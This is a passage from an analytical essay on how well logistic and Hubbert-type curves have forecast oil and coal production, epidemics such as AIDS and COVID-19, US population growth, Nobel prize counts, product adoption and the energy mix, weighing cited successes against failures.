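Richard Nehring tested the method on two American oil basins, one of them the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. He reports in Oil & Gas Journal's *Post-Hubbert challenge is to find new methods to predict production, EUR* that it was clearly wrong in both by 2000. The discovery peak had moved earlier and the production peak later. The gap between them had grown to 40–80 years, too long to be useful for forecasting.

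The peaks in discovery and production can move apart for the same reason. When an old field turns out to hold more oil than geologists first thought, they credit the extra oil to the year they found the field, which raises the total for early discoveries. Companies extract that oil decades later, so it adds to recent production. A forecaster using the original field sizes would miss both changes.

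Permian production has since moved even further from any curve fitted early on. The basin produced 6.6 million barrels a day in 2025, about 48% of the American total, according to EIA's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026). That is over two thirds of what the whole country produced in 1970.

Nehring also suggested why the record for the country as a whole had looked so regular. Exploration began very early, in what proved to be minor basins, with drills that could not go deep. Most discoveries in the major basins came between 1910 and 1950. As a result, the United States had the most symmetrical discovery record of any large producer, so the case that made Hubbert's method famous was unusually favourable to it.

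### Coal

In *A global coal production forecast with multi-Hubbert cycle analysis* (2010), Tadeusz Patzek and Gregory Croft fitted several Hubbert curves to past coal production and added them up. The combined curve for existing coalfields peaked near 2011, at 160 exajoules a year, and fell to half that by 2047. They thought new mines were unlikely to reverse the decline.

A single bell curve with those dates would have put output about 11% below its peak by 2025. Instead, coal set another record that year, and world consumption grew by 0.7%. China's production has risen by 82% in 20 years, and India's also reached a record in 2025.

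Hubbert's 1956 curve for coal, based on a survey of recoverable coal, peaked around 2150, about 140 years later than Patzek and Croft's. It's too early to judge that date, and coal use may well decline long before then for other reasons. But the gap shows how much the forecast peak depends on how the ceiling is estimated. Curves fitted to production reflect only the deposits people have chosen to mine so far, and adding more curves can't account for mines that haven't opened.

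Production can rise and fall along a Hubbert curve even if the resource is not running out. Deming cites Pennsylvania's anthracite mines, whose output closely followed a symmetrical Hubbert curve. Production fell because customers stopped buying anthracite, and plenty of it remains in the ground.

### Conventional oil and the moving ceiling

Defenders of Hubbert start from the undisputed point that extraction of a finite resource must eventually peak. Many regions have already passed a high point. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert's model* cites a 2004 count in which production had peaked or levelled off in 68 of 99 producing countries. An article from the International Association for Energy Economics (IAEE) estimates from industry data on discoveries that resource limits had taken hold in about two thirds of these countries.

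Resilience's *A Tale of Four Predictions* compares two regions to argue that technology can't prevent production from declining after a peak. Production in the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii had fallen by more than half since 1970. The North Sea, which companies developed later and with much better equipment, peaked in 1999 and also declined quickly. The American example failed when shale production took off. The North Sea example has held up better, as all of Europe accounted for only 3.3% of the world's crude in 2025.

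Hubbert's defenders usually respond to the shale revival by saying that he was forecasting conventional oil, which flows readily from ordinary wells. This defence has some merit, since his reserve figures covered oil that existing methods could produce, and he listed oil shale and tar sands separately. He also expected better methods to recover more from known fields eventually, though he thought this would slow the decline without moving the peak.

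But defenders have to be consistent about which oil they count. *World peak oil production still years away* suggests that Hubbert might have said he meant conventional onshore oil, yet his 150 billion barrels included 20 billion from offshore. Deffeyes can't use this defence, because he said his world data included tar sands and deep water. He left out only the liquids that come from natural gas, arguing that widening the definition of oil doesn't find any more of it. Counting those liquids raises American output in 2025 from 13.7 to 21.1 million barrels a day. But crude alone broke the old American record, so the definition doesn't explain why the forecast failed there.

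A forecast limited to conventional oil is also less useful, because refiners and finance ministries need to know how much oil will be available, whatever rock it comes from. If the forecaster excludes each new source from the definition after it appears, the forecast can't be proven wrong.

Critics argue that the ceiling moves with price, technology and policy. Hubbert's own examples from 1956 support them. Oil output in Illinois had peaked around 1910 and declined for decades, until prospectors began using the seismograph in 1937 and production rose to a second, much higher peak in 1940. Hubbert expected a third cycle there. He used Ohio to illustrate a completed rise and decline, with a peak in 1896, but Deming reports that Ohio's output in 2019 exceeded that peak. Hubbert accepted in principle that a production curve could have several maxima, but he drew only one in his national forecast.

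Policy affected even the date when US oil production peaked. In the late 1950s, foreign oil delivered to the East Coast cost 60 to 70% less than American crude. In March 1959 the government imposed mandatory limits on imports, and domestic output began to rise again. Cavallo argues that without those limits American production would in effect have peaked in 1957, with huge amounts of cheap oil still in the ground.

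Falling demand can also end growth in oil production. High prices after 1979 cut world oil use by about 16% in a few years. The Energy Institute reports that petrol and diesel consumption in China has now been falling for two years. If that decline spreads to other countries, world production could peak with most of the remaining oil unwanted, and a curve fitted to past output would not predict it.

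Cavallo interprets Hubbert's ceiling as the oil that is easy to extract under the prices, technology and rules of the period, not as all the oil there is. This explains why a higher ceiling would have given a worse date for the American peak, even though higher estimates of the total now look better. In 1957 the economist Richard Gonzalez defended an official estimate of 300 billion barrels, which now looks far better than Hubbert's 150 or 200 billion. But with 350 billion barrels, the logistic model puts the peak in 1982, at about 15 million barrels a day. Production peaked in 1970, and oil that companies could reach only decades later did nothing to delay it. To date a peak this way, a forecaster must therefore estimate how much oil will be cheap enough to extract before the peak, which requires forecasting prices, technology and policy rather than relying on the production record alone.

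## The record in epidemics

The logistic curve suits epidemics better than oil fields, because infected people infect others and the supply of uninfected people can run out. Suppose everyone in a population of K people mixes at random and nobody recovers. If N people are infected, the rate of new infections is proportional both to N and to the share of people still uninfected, so dN/dt = rN(1 - N/K), which is the logistic equation. When people recover, cumulative infections still follow an S-curve, but they level off before everyone has caught the disease. This curve is close to logistic if each early case infects, on average, only slightly more than one other person.

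Most outbreaks end long before they run out of people to infect. SARS infected about 250 people in the Toronto area in 2003, out of a population of millions. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* attributes the slowdown to control measures and to people avoiding contact. Such a ceiling on total infections lasts only as long as the measures and the caution do. A new variant that evades immunity can also raise the ceiling by making people susceptible again.

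Changes in testing and reporting distort the curve even when the epidemic is regular. If infections fall by 10% in a week while the share that tests detect rises by 20%, reported cases grow by 8%. Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure?*, compared five records of daily COVID-19 deaths in New York State and found large differences. One record jumped in May 2020, when it began to include probable cases. Another showed a negative number of deaths on 19 April because of a correction to earlier figures.

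### A bell curve for AIDS

The idea of forecasting an epidemic from the shape of its curve predates the standard mathematical models of how infections spread. *A model for the spread of infectious diseases compatible with case data* traces it to William Farr, who proposed in 1840 that epidemics rise and fall along a bell curve. In 1990, Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir applied Farr's law to yearly AIDS cases in the United States up to 1987.

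The method divides each year's cases by the previous year's, then divides each of these ratios by the one before it. On a normal bell curve this second ratio is constant, and Bregman and Langmuir used 0.8647. If cases double in one year, they then grow by factors of 1.73, 1.50, 1.29 and 1.12 over the next four years and fall in the fifth. Assuming this constant ratio therefore guarantees a peak within a few years.

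Bregman and Langmuir forecast that US AIDS cases would peak in late 1988 and total about 200,000. Yearly cases peaked in the early 1990s, and by the end of 2003 the country had recorded more than 900,000. Wider official definitions of AIDS explain part of the gap, but the forecast was still far too low.

Evidence against the forecast already existed when it was published. Nishiura (2007), in *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, describes how critics cited a late-1980s survey implying that about five times as many people already had HIV as the forecast predicted would develop AIDS. AIDS typically appears around ten years after infection, so the cases diagnosed by 1987 provided little information about recent infections. Without effective treatment, most of those infected would eventually develop AIDS.

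Simple extrapolation can also overestimate an epidemic. A Japanese working group assumed that HIV infections would keep growing in a straight line from their 1985–1992 trend, and its forecast of later AIDS cases was too high. The group also misjudged what share of infections doctors had diagnosed.

Specialists quickly rejected the American forecast, but Nishiura found later papers by non-specialists that cited it as established theory. *COVID-19 pandemic and Farr's law* applied the same law to COVID-19.

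### COVID-19 totals that were too low

*Prediction of Epidemic Trends in COVID-19 with Logistic Model and Machine Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) fitted a logistic curve to data up to mid-June 2020 and used its ceiling in a forecast with Prophet. It forecast 14.12 million cases worldwide in all, with the number of people infected at one time peaking in late October. That peak comes later than the peak in new cases. Reported cases passed 14.12 million in July, three months before the forecast peak. By September 2021 they had reached at least ten times that number, as Sandberg and colleagues noted.

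The way Wang and colleagues set the ceiling made a low total likely. If a fitted curve had already passed its point of fastest growth, they took its value just 20 days ahead as the ceiling. They judged that Brazil, Russia, India, Peru and Indonesia had all passed that point, but India's daily cases did not reach their first peak until September. They forecast that Brazil would end with about 1.7 million cases, and it passed that number in July.

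Tiwari, Kumar and Guleria (2020), in *Outbreak Trends of Coronavirus Disease–2019 in India*, made an earlier forecast for India based on the pattern in China. Using data up to 3 April, they predicted a peak in the second half of that month, about 69,000 cases, and control by the end of May. China's outbreak had peaked under very strict measures, so there was no reason to expect the same pattern in India unless its own measures worked equally well.

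The estimates for Singapore changed as more data arrived. In *Predicting of the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Epidemic Using Estimation of Parameters*, Kartono, Wahyudi and colleagues (2021) fitted a logistic curve to four successively longer records, the first ending on 23 May 2020.

| Fit | Ceiling (cases) | Midpoint | r (per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 31,835 | 30 April | 0.115 |
| Second | 42,432 | 7 May | 0.081 |
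| Third | 57,639 | 22 May | 0.046 |
| Fourth | 58,422 | 25 May | 0.042 |

The first fit seemed to include three weeks of data from beyond its midpoint, yet its ceiling was 45% too low. This is a serious problem for any rule that trusts a logistic fit once the data extend past the fitted midpoint. Kartono and colleagues suspect that r fell because policy and behaviour improved. But fits with higher ceilings tend to have a lower r anyway, so the decline alone is not evidence that either improved.

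They judged the model good for prediction because R² was above 95% and the last fitted ceiling almost equalled the 58,432 cases reported by the end of December. By then the wave had been over for months, so the match shows only that the curve could fit the wave after it ended.

### The IHME forecasts

The most influential curve fit of the COVID-19 pandemic came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. The institute chose curve fitting because standard epidemic models assumed random mixing and predicted millions of American deaths, according to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*. It fitted its curves to deaths, which it considered more reliable than case counts.

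Aravkin (2020), a member of the team, describes a statistical model in which each location's forecast also drew on data from the others. In its basic form, the model fitted daily deaths with a single Gaussian bell curve, so the decline mirrored the rise. The team later allowed sums of several bell curves.

The first forecast, in late March 2020, put peak hospital demand in the second week of April and total American deaths over four months at 81,114. It also predicted that deaths would fall below ten a day by the first week of June, according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness. The timing of the peak was roughly right, since daily deaths peaked in April. But hundreds of people were still dying each day in early June, and the total reached about 150,000 by the end of July. *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths* had warned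 that the method could not easily capture slow declines or resurgences.

The intervals around the daily forecasts were also unreliable. In *Learning as We Go* (2020), Marchant, Samia and colleagues checked next-day forecasts for every state, and Chin and colleagues checked forecasts for New York from one to 14 days ahead. Only about 5% of outcomes should have fallen outside the 95% intervals.

| Version of the model | States outside the interval, next day | New York outcomes outside the interval |
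|---|---|---|
| Late March | 51–76% | 46% |
| April | 0–26% | 26% |
| Early May | 55% | 47% |

The April improvement came from wider intervals, and the central forecasts were no more accurate than before. For New York, the intervals covered roughly 300 to 2,000 deaths a day, too wide to be much use in planning. In the first version, the errors also changed direction overnight. Deaths fell below the interval in 47% of states on 30 March and above it in 51% the next day.

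Irregular reporting probably explains some of this. An interval around a smooth curve leaves out the daily noise in the counts, which matters most when forecasting the next day's figure. Consistent with this, Chin and colleagues found that the first and last versions covered outcomes better a week ahead than a day ahead. King and colleagues studied accumulated errors in epidemic fits, which could also have narrowed the intervals.

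Noise can't explain the errors in forecasts of intensive care beds. IHME's forecasts for New York made between 25 and 31 March overestimated the beds needed on 1 April, and the true number fell below their intervals even though these were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. In late April, IHME forecast that no beds would be in use by mid-May, which was far too low.

Chin and colleagues link expected bed shortages to New York's decision to discharge more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes, where over 5,800 residents died. But the state issued the directive on 25 March, the day of the first IHME forecast they examined, so other projections must have contributed. They don't establish how many of the deaths the transfers caused.

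Other methods did little better in New York. Across IHME's model and three others, only 10.2% of forecasts came within 10% of the death counts used to fit the models. The model with the best prediction intervals, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, started on 16 April, too late to inform the main decisions.

In May, IHME switched to a hybrid of curve fitting and an epidemic model. Its staff later tested peak forecasts from a group of mostly mechanistic models in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021). The median error in the date of peak deaths was eight days for forecasts made one week before the peak, 20 days for those made six weeks before and 29 days for those made eight weeks before. Forecast peaks tended to be about a week too early.

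A forecaster who always said the peak was today would have been wrong by seven to 13 days in the one-week group and by 56 to 62 days in the eight-week group. The models barely beat this rule at one week but halved its error at eight weeks. The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting, because it included only peaks that eventually came.

### Recognising a peak afterwards

The more successful fits detected peaks that had already happened. For the SARS outbreak in Toronto, *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* used one Richards curve per wave. The procedure fits a curve to the running total each day and starts a new curve if the estimates settle and then drift again.

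New cases in the first wave peaked on 25 March 2003. Fitting the curve to data up to that day gave a ceiling of 60 cases, with an interval of 55 to 65. Ten days later, the estimate was 141, close to the actual total of 144. The paper reports that the method could detect the start of the second wave five days after it began on 27 April, and that wave's peak after seven.

The five-day figure is hard to accept. The supposed warning was that the estimated peak of the first wave moved only about two hours earlier when data from 29 April to 2 May were added to the fit. The estimated date of the low point between the waves kept moving until 18 May. The study was also retrospective and used the dates when patients first had symptoms, which health officials learn only after a delay.

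The curve fitted to the first wave gave the right total for that wave, but the whole outbreak reached 249 cases. No fit to the first wave could have forecast the second, which began with a single undetected case.

Zika in Brazil gave a similar result for the final total. Zhao, Musa and colleagues fitted logistic, Gompertz and Richards curves to outbreaks in eight places in 2015 and 2016 (*Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, 2019). The best fits all had an R² above 0.995. When they cut the data off earlier and earlier, the estimated final size stayed close to its eventual value only while the data extended past the turning point.

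They also tried setting the turning point, t0, in advance instead of estimating it from the case data. Mosquito numbers in Brazil fall around May, so they fixed t0 at the start of February, March or April. This can help because early data determine the growth rate r and the product K exp(-r t0), so a known t0 gives the ceiling K. But t0 has to be accurate. The logistic fit for Pernambuco implies early growth of about 4.5% a day, and at that rate moving t0 by 30 days changes an estimate of K from early data nearly fourfold. Knowing the season narrows the range of possible outbreak sizes but doesn't determine the size.

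### The Shanghai forecast

One forecast correctly dated a peak in advance. In *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown*, Jiang, Yin and colleagues (2022) predicted that daily cases would start to fall around 13 April 2022. They finished the forecast on 10 April and submitted it to a preprint server on 12 April. Daily cases began to fall on the 13th, and the total passed 300,000 the next day, also as forecast.

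They didn't use a logistic curve. Their equation was

dp/dt = k[p(t) - u p(t - τ)]

where p is the total number infected so far, τ is the time from infection to a positive test, and u reflects how many of those people are then in quarantine. The bracket represents infected people still able to infect others, and k is how many people each of them infects per day.

The forecast had several advantages over the forecasts that failed. The lockdown had begun on 28 March, so the data already showed its effect. The city tested everyone once or twice a day, which made the counts unusually complete. The government kept the policy in place, and the peak was only three days away. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, forecast months ahead for countries whose policies and testing were still changing.

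The longer forecasts from the same paper were less stable. A fit to cases from 11 to 21 April implied that daily cases would fall below 1,000 by about 11 May. Without the last day, the fit implied that they would stay above 1,000 until early June. Jiang and colleagues considered the first result too optimistic and preferred the second, to allow for looser controls. Cases fell below 1,000 in mid-May, much closer to the first forecast. They also forecast more than 4,800 deaths in Taiwan, where 8,283 people had died by early August.

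### Which successes get published

One correct forecast of an exact date is weak evidence for a method if many people are forecasting. If 20 teams each picked a day in the coming week at random, there would be a 95% chance that at least one was right. Nobody has counted the forecasts for Shanghai, but Friedman and colleagues found 386 COVID-19 models worldwide. Only seven qualified for their test, which required coverage of enough countries and adequate public records of old forecasts.

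Researchers who write after a wave can choose a case where the model worked. Deif and El-Naggar (2021), in *Modeling the COVID-19 spread, a case study of Egypt*, report that a logistic model predicted the peak and the final size "to a high degree of correctness" between April and October 2020. A second wave arrived while they were revising the paper, and they had to extend the study. If the journal had accepted the paper a few months earlier, it would have reported only the successful prediction.

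Critics also select their cases. Sandberg and colleagues collected failures to illustrate their argument and say they had no comprehensive set of COVID-19 forecasts, so the published cases can't show how often logistic forecasts succeed. Chin and colleagues recommend specifying performance tests in advance, as in a clinical trial, and running them before officials receive the forecasts. Specifying the tests in advance would prevent forecasters from choosing a favourable measure of success afterwards.

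### Limits that better data don't remove

Castro and colleagues argue that nobody can precisely forecast an epidemic's turning point, and their argument depends on a threshold. If people enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, a share p/(p + q) remains exposed in the long run. Confinement then cuts the number of people each case infects from R0 to R0 × p/(p + q), and it produces a peak only if the result is below 1.

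Their artificial data show how misleading a slowdown can be. With the parameters they used, growth falls from about 40% a day to 2% a day, and the doubling time lengthens from under two days to a month. But cases still don't peak until the virus runs short of people to infect. In the formula for the peak date, small changes in p matter enormously:

| Share of confined people leaving per day | Peak, in days after confinement begins |
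|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54 |
| 0.2% | 62 |
| 0.3% | 87 |
| 0.7% (the value in the artificial data) | none from confinement |

A logistic or Gompertz curve can't represent an epidemic that slows without stopping. Fitting one assumes that a peak will come, but officials often want to know whether it will.

The argument is strongest near the threshold. Even there, the fit to the artificial data gave confinement only a 3% chance of success, so it put almost all the probability on the correct answer about whether a peak would come. Castro and colleagues also accept that short-range forecasts can be reliable, which is consistent with a three-day forecast like Shanghai's. In Spain, forecasts remained uncertain even after the peak. Cases departed from the most likely path after about two weeks, and the estimated end of the epidemic ranged over about three months.

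Chance sets another limit. Drake (2005), in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, asked how much the size of an outbreak would vary if the forecaster knew the rates of infection and removal exactly. The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For an outbreak that starts with one person, with each case infecting R others on average and R below 1, its square is

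R(1 + R)/(1 - R)

The coefficient of variation in outbreak size, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, falls below 1 only if R is less than 0.414. Infectious people must then be removed at least 2.41 times as fast as they infect others. At R = 0.9, the average outbreak has ten cases and the standard deviation is about 41. Drake also simulated outbreaks that spread freely until an intervention controlled them. In the examples, the coefficient was always above 1 and grew with the delay before the intervention.

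This severely limits forecasts made before or at the very start of an outbreak. It matters less later, because chance differences between cases average out. With 100 independent cases at the start instead of one, the coefficient is a tenth as large. Drake also excludes diseases spread by mosquitoes or other carriers, and those whose rates change during the outbreak, as with SARS.

The timing of an epidemic can be more predictable than its size. *Fundamental Limits to the Precision of Early Warning Systems for Epidemics* (Drake, 2005) cites meningitis in West Africa, where a seasonal wind makes the timing highly predictable but not the number of cases.

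### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike an oil field, people in an epidemic respond to forecasts. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* recounts that, early in the pandemic, standard epidemic models projected millions of deaths in the United States and Europe unless governments introduced countermeasures. Governments imposed restrictions, and many people changed their behaviour. If the warnings contributed to these changes, they helped prevent the projected deaths.

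A projection of deaths without a response can't be scored simply by comparing it with the deaths that followed, because there was a response. It would be fairer to compare it with the number of people who would have died without one, but nobody observed that. The opposite feedback is also possible, since a forecast that the peak is near may encourage people to relax, and so delay the peak or start another wave.

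IHME's *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator days and deaths* (2020) explicitly assumed that every state without social distancing would adopt it within a week and that all states would maintain it throughout the epidemic. Many states relaxed their restrictions in May, which explains part of the error in the summer totals but not why the prediction intervals missed even the next day's deaths in most states.

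The argument that people act on a forecast and so make it wrong is also a poor defence of forecasts that were too low. Prevention could explain why fewer people died than a forecaster had warned, but not why there were more than four times as many AIDS cases as Bregman and Langmuir predicted. Their forecast could have caused that difference only by making people careless, and most of the infections had already happened when it was published.

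## The record in populations, products and energy technologies

### The American population

Pearl and Reed's curve for the United States forecast the population well for about forty years and then failed badly. The curve was fitted to the censuses up to 1910 and had a ceiling of 197 million people and a midpoint in 1914. This implied that the population would grow fastest around then and by less in every later decade.

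The table compares the curve's values, as Pearl and colleagues printed them in 1940, with the census counts in Pflaumer's *Forecasting the U.S. Population with the Gompertz Growth Curve*. All figures are in millions. The counts include Alaska and Hawaii, which the curve excludes, but the two states together had fewer than a million people in 1960.

| Year | Total on the curve | Actual total | Growth over the decade on the curve | Actual growth |
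|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 106.0 | 15.4 | 13.8 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 123.2 | 15.0 | 17.2 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 132.2 | 13.9 | 9.0 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 151.3 | 12.4 | 19.2 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 | 10.6 | 28.0 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 203.2 | 8.7 | 23.9 |

In 1950 the total was still within 2% of the curve, but only because a slow decade and a fast one had offset each other. Growth in the 1940s was 55% higher than forecast. Checking only the totals would have missed this error in the slope.

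The population passed the ceiling in the mid-1960s and reached 309 million in 2010, 57% above it. The largest increase in any decade up to 2010 came in the 1990s, about 80 years after the forecast peak in growth.

The curve failed because Americans began to marry earlier and have more children. Davis reports in *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s* that 51% of women aged 20 to 24 were married in 1940 and 70% in 1959. Births reached a new high in the late 1950s instead of declining. Davis calls the curve's future course "wholly unbelievable" because its most basic assumption no longer held.

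Pearl and Reed always said that a population would stay on its curve only while the conditions of growth did not change seriously. They promised to fit a new curve if the evidence showed such a change. But the preliminary 1940 count was 3.6% below the curve, and Pearl and colleagues could not tell whether this was a passing fluctuation or the start of a different trend.

They refitted the curve anyway, using all the censuses up to 1940. The slow growth of the 1930s lowered the ceiling to 184 million and moved the midpoint back to 1910. The new curve matched the past better, with a typical gap of 0.88 million instead of 1.37 million, but its forecasts were worse. It was 5% too low in 1950 and 15% too low in 1960, while the original was 2% and 11% too low in those years.

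Demographers with much more detailed methods also missed the baby boom. Pflaumer notes that a respected forecast from 1943 underestimated yearly growth by an average of one percentage point. Davis reports that even after the boom had begun, the Census Bureau's highest projection of births for the 1950s was too low.

Forecasters have also expected declines to end sooner than they did. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart of United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates. The projections repeatedly showed the rates levelling off, while the actual rates kept falling.

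### Hold-out tests on the census

Pflaumer ran a hold-out test with several forecast dates. He fitted several curves to the censuses from 1790 to 1890, then from 1790 to 1900, and so on up to 2000, and compared each forecast with all later counts up to 2010. He measured errors in the average yearly growth rate. As a naive benchmark, he assumed that the growth rate of the latest decade would continue.

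The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points a year. The quadratic and cubic curves are polynomials in time, with no ceiling.

| Forecast length | Logistic | Gompertz | Constant growth rate | Cubic | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 50 years | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 100 years | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

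An error of 0.51 percentage points a year makes a forecast about 23% too low after 50 years. The logistic forecasts were too low on average from all twelve starting dates. They were more accurate than the naive benchmark, which continues the latest growth rate, from the first three dates (1890, 1900 and 1910) but less accurate from the nine later ones.

Constant growth is not a safe assumption over long periods. In 1775 the clergyman Edward Wigglesworth extrapolated the American colonies' growth of 2.8% a year to a population of 640 million in 1975. The actual population was less than 220 million.

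The Gompertz curve did better than the logistic at forecasting totals, but it was useless for dating the peak in growth. Fitted to the censuses up to 1890, it had a ceiling of 12 billion people and a peak in about 2271. With data up to 1950, the ceiling was 411 million and the peak was in 1950. With data up to 2010, the ceiling was 1.37 billion and the peak was in 2076. It still forecast totals fairly well because the early part of a Gompertz curve looks much the same for many ceilings.

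The quadratic curve forecast best by a wide margin. On this curve the yearly addition rises in a straight line and never peaks. The physicist James Stevens fitted one to the data up to 1880 and published a forecast of 287.8 million for the year 2000. The census later counted 281.4 million. But all these forecasts concern one country, and those from different starting dates share most of their data because their periods overlap. Pflaumer warns against generalising from the success of the polynomials, and a forecaster in 1900 had no good reason to choose Stevens's curve over the cubic, which gave forecasts that were too high.

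At the next census, the logistic came closer than the other three forecasts, although Pflaumer had dismissed it as a guide to the future because it would underestimate growth. Fitted to US data up to 2010, with a ceiling of 485 million and a midpoint around 1985, it forecast that the population would grow by 23.0 million between 2010 and 2020. The official increase was 22.7 million. The Gompertz curve gave 28.5 million, the quadratic 29.2 million and the Census Bureau's own projection 31.2 million. One good decade can't outweigh the earlier record, but it shows how much the ranking of methods depends on the period.

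### The Nobel laureates

Modis fitted a logistic curve to the number of American Nobel laureates from 1901 to 1987 and forecast that the country would win fewer prizes. Golden and Zantek (2004), in *Inaccurate forecasts of the logistic growth model for nobel prizes*, criticised the result. According to *Statistical Framework* (2024), a later study of the same prizes, the curve implied about 235 American prizes by the end of 2002, and the actual number was 270.

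Modis accepted that the forecast was 18% too low after ten years, but replied that it had simply been unlucky. If each data point has an uncertainty of 10%, he argued, an error of 18% is within the expected range at 95% confidence. (The totals of 235 and 270 give a shortfall of 13%, so the two sides may have compared different dates or versions of the forecast.)

The reply is correct in a narrow sense, because a single miss inside a stated margin doesn't refute a method. But the margin he cites is for the ceiling, which the curve approaches only in the distant future. A forecast ten or fifteen years ahead should be much closer, because most of the prizes in the total have already been awarded. If the United States had won 190 prizes by 1987, then the curve forecast 45 more over the next 15 years and the country won 80, so the forecast of new prizes was 44% too low.

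The assumed uncertainty of 10% is also generous. *Statistical Framework* describes the fit to the data up to 1987 as excellent, which suggests that the running total stayed well within 10% of the curve. If so, the expected error should be smaller too.

A wide margin also makes the forecast less useful. A range of 20% around 235 runs from 188 to 282. With 190 prizes already awarded, that range would include both an abrupt end to American prizes and a faster pace than the country achieved. The forecast is not refuted if it has this margin, but then it never supported the claim of a coming decline.

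Modis later tried a model in which Americans and other nationalities compete for prizes. Fitted to data up to 2009, it implied that each side would win about half of all future prizes. A single logistic curve can't represent this outcome, because it implies that Americans eventually stop winning prizes.

### Products and the value of a known ceiling

Studies of products can draw on many completed series. In a study published in 1993, Peg Young fitted nine growth curves to many technological series and compared their forecasts. No curve was best for every kind of data, so Young proposed using the characteristics of a series to choose a curve before fitting any. This at least prevents forecasters from picking the curve whose result they like best.

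In 1995, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam compared 17 curves on 25 records of telephone use. The simple logistic and Gompertz curves generally forecast better than more complicated ones. The extra parameters helped the complicated curves fit past data, but short records had too little data to estimate those parameters well enough for forecasting. In their 2006 review of 25 years of research, they concluded that few questions about forecasting the spread of innovations had been settled.

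The other product studies gave similar results. For New Zealand's electricity, the best model changed with the length of the forecast. Bemmaor and Lee's flexible version of the Bass curve was more accurate than the original one period ahead, but its accuracy fell faster over longer forecasts. The Bass curve has a practical advantage before launch because forecasters can borrow its parameters from similar products. Once sales data exist, the evidence gives no general reason to prefer it to the logistic or the Gompertz. Simple extrapolation can rival all three for forecasts one or two periods ahead.

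Knowing the ceiling can matter more than the choice of curve. In the noisy version of the running example, the fit made in year 6 with an unknown ceiling had an average error of 38 units in the yearly additions up to year 12. With a known ceiling of 1,000, the logit regression correctly puts the peak in year 10, and the average error falls to about 3 units.

But the ceiling has to be roughly right. If the forecaster assumes 2,000, the same calculation puts the peak just after year 12, and the average miss is 43 units, slightly worse than with no outside information. The number of households can be a good ceiling for a product that nearly every household will buy once, but for most new products, nobody knows in advance what share of households will buy.

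### What long-range forecasts achieved by method

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares much broader kinds of forecasting. It covers 761 assessable forecasts, each made at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Researchers could establish what had happened for 435 of them.

A forecast counted as a success if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, or three years for a ten-year forecast. If the document gave a range of dates, the event had to happen within that range.

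| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time. Forecasts based on quantitative trends did significantly better than those based on scenarios and expert opinion, but their difference from models could easily be due to chance. When the predicted events occurred, the trend forecasts missed the date by 5.4 years on average.

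Extrapolation did better than expert opinion in this comparison, but differences between the source documents and their subjects may explain much of the gap. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one document, a 1964 RAND Corporation study. The quantitative trends came from three reports, with success rates of 68% for a NASA report on space, 43% for a United Nations report on urban populations and 20% for a report on agriculture.

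Mullins also concludes that every method beats guessing, but the test only found no method significantly worse than a guess. Expert opinion succeeded less often than guesses were estimated to, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often (36%) as those for ten years (34%), partly because the permitted error grows with the forecast period. For example, an error of six years counts as a failure in a ten-year forecast but as a success in a 20-year one.

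Mullins didn't test logistic fits separately, so the 48% can't be read as their success rate. The result supports using the past trend as a starting point, but gives no evidence that bending it towards a fitted ceiling improves the forecast.

### The energy mix

Cesare Marchetti thought that the early history of an energy source fixed its whole future, and that wars, depressions and price swings caused only temporary departures from that path. His substitution model had described more than a century of data with a few constants, because the ratio of each source's share to the rest of the market largely followed straight lines on a logarithmic scale. The model projected that coal would continue its long decline and that natural gas would become the main source.

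Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, plotted data up to 2017 on a graph that Marchetti had published in 1987. Coal and gas began to diverge from the model's lines in the mid-1960s and have moved further away since. Only oil roughly followed the forecast, and it also diverged in the last ten years. Modis concluded that the model was "unquestionably no longer valid". According to BP's statistics, coal still supplied 28% of the world's energy in 2017 and gas 23%.

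Defenders of the model long expected the deviations to disappear. Modis notes that researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, where much of this work began, were still using the model unchanged in 2002. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil had argued in 2000 that the oil shock of 1973 set off forces that reshaped the whole system. Fisher and Pry had themselves warned that a substitution may stop early if the old technology keeps a protected part of the market.

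Modis then fitted a new substitution model to the data since 1965. He looked for combinations of fuels that would give straight lines, and found them by grouping coal with oil and gas with hydroelectricity. He justifies the grouping by arguing that coal and oil pollute more. But he chose the groups partly because they gave straight lines, so the straightness is weak evidence that the trends will last.

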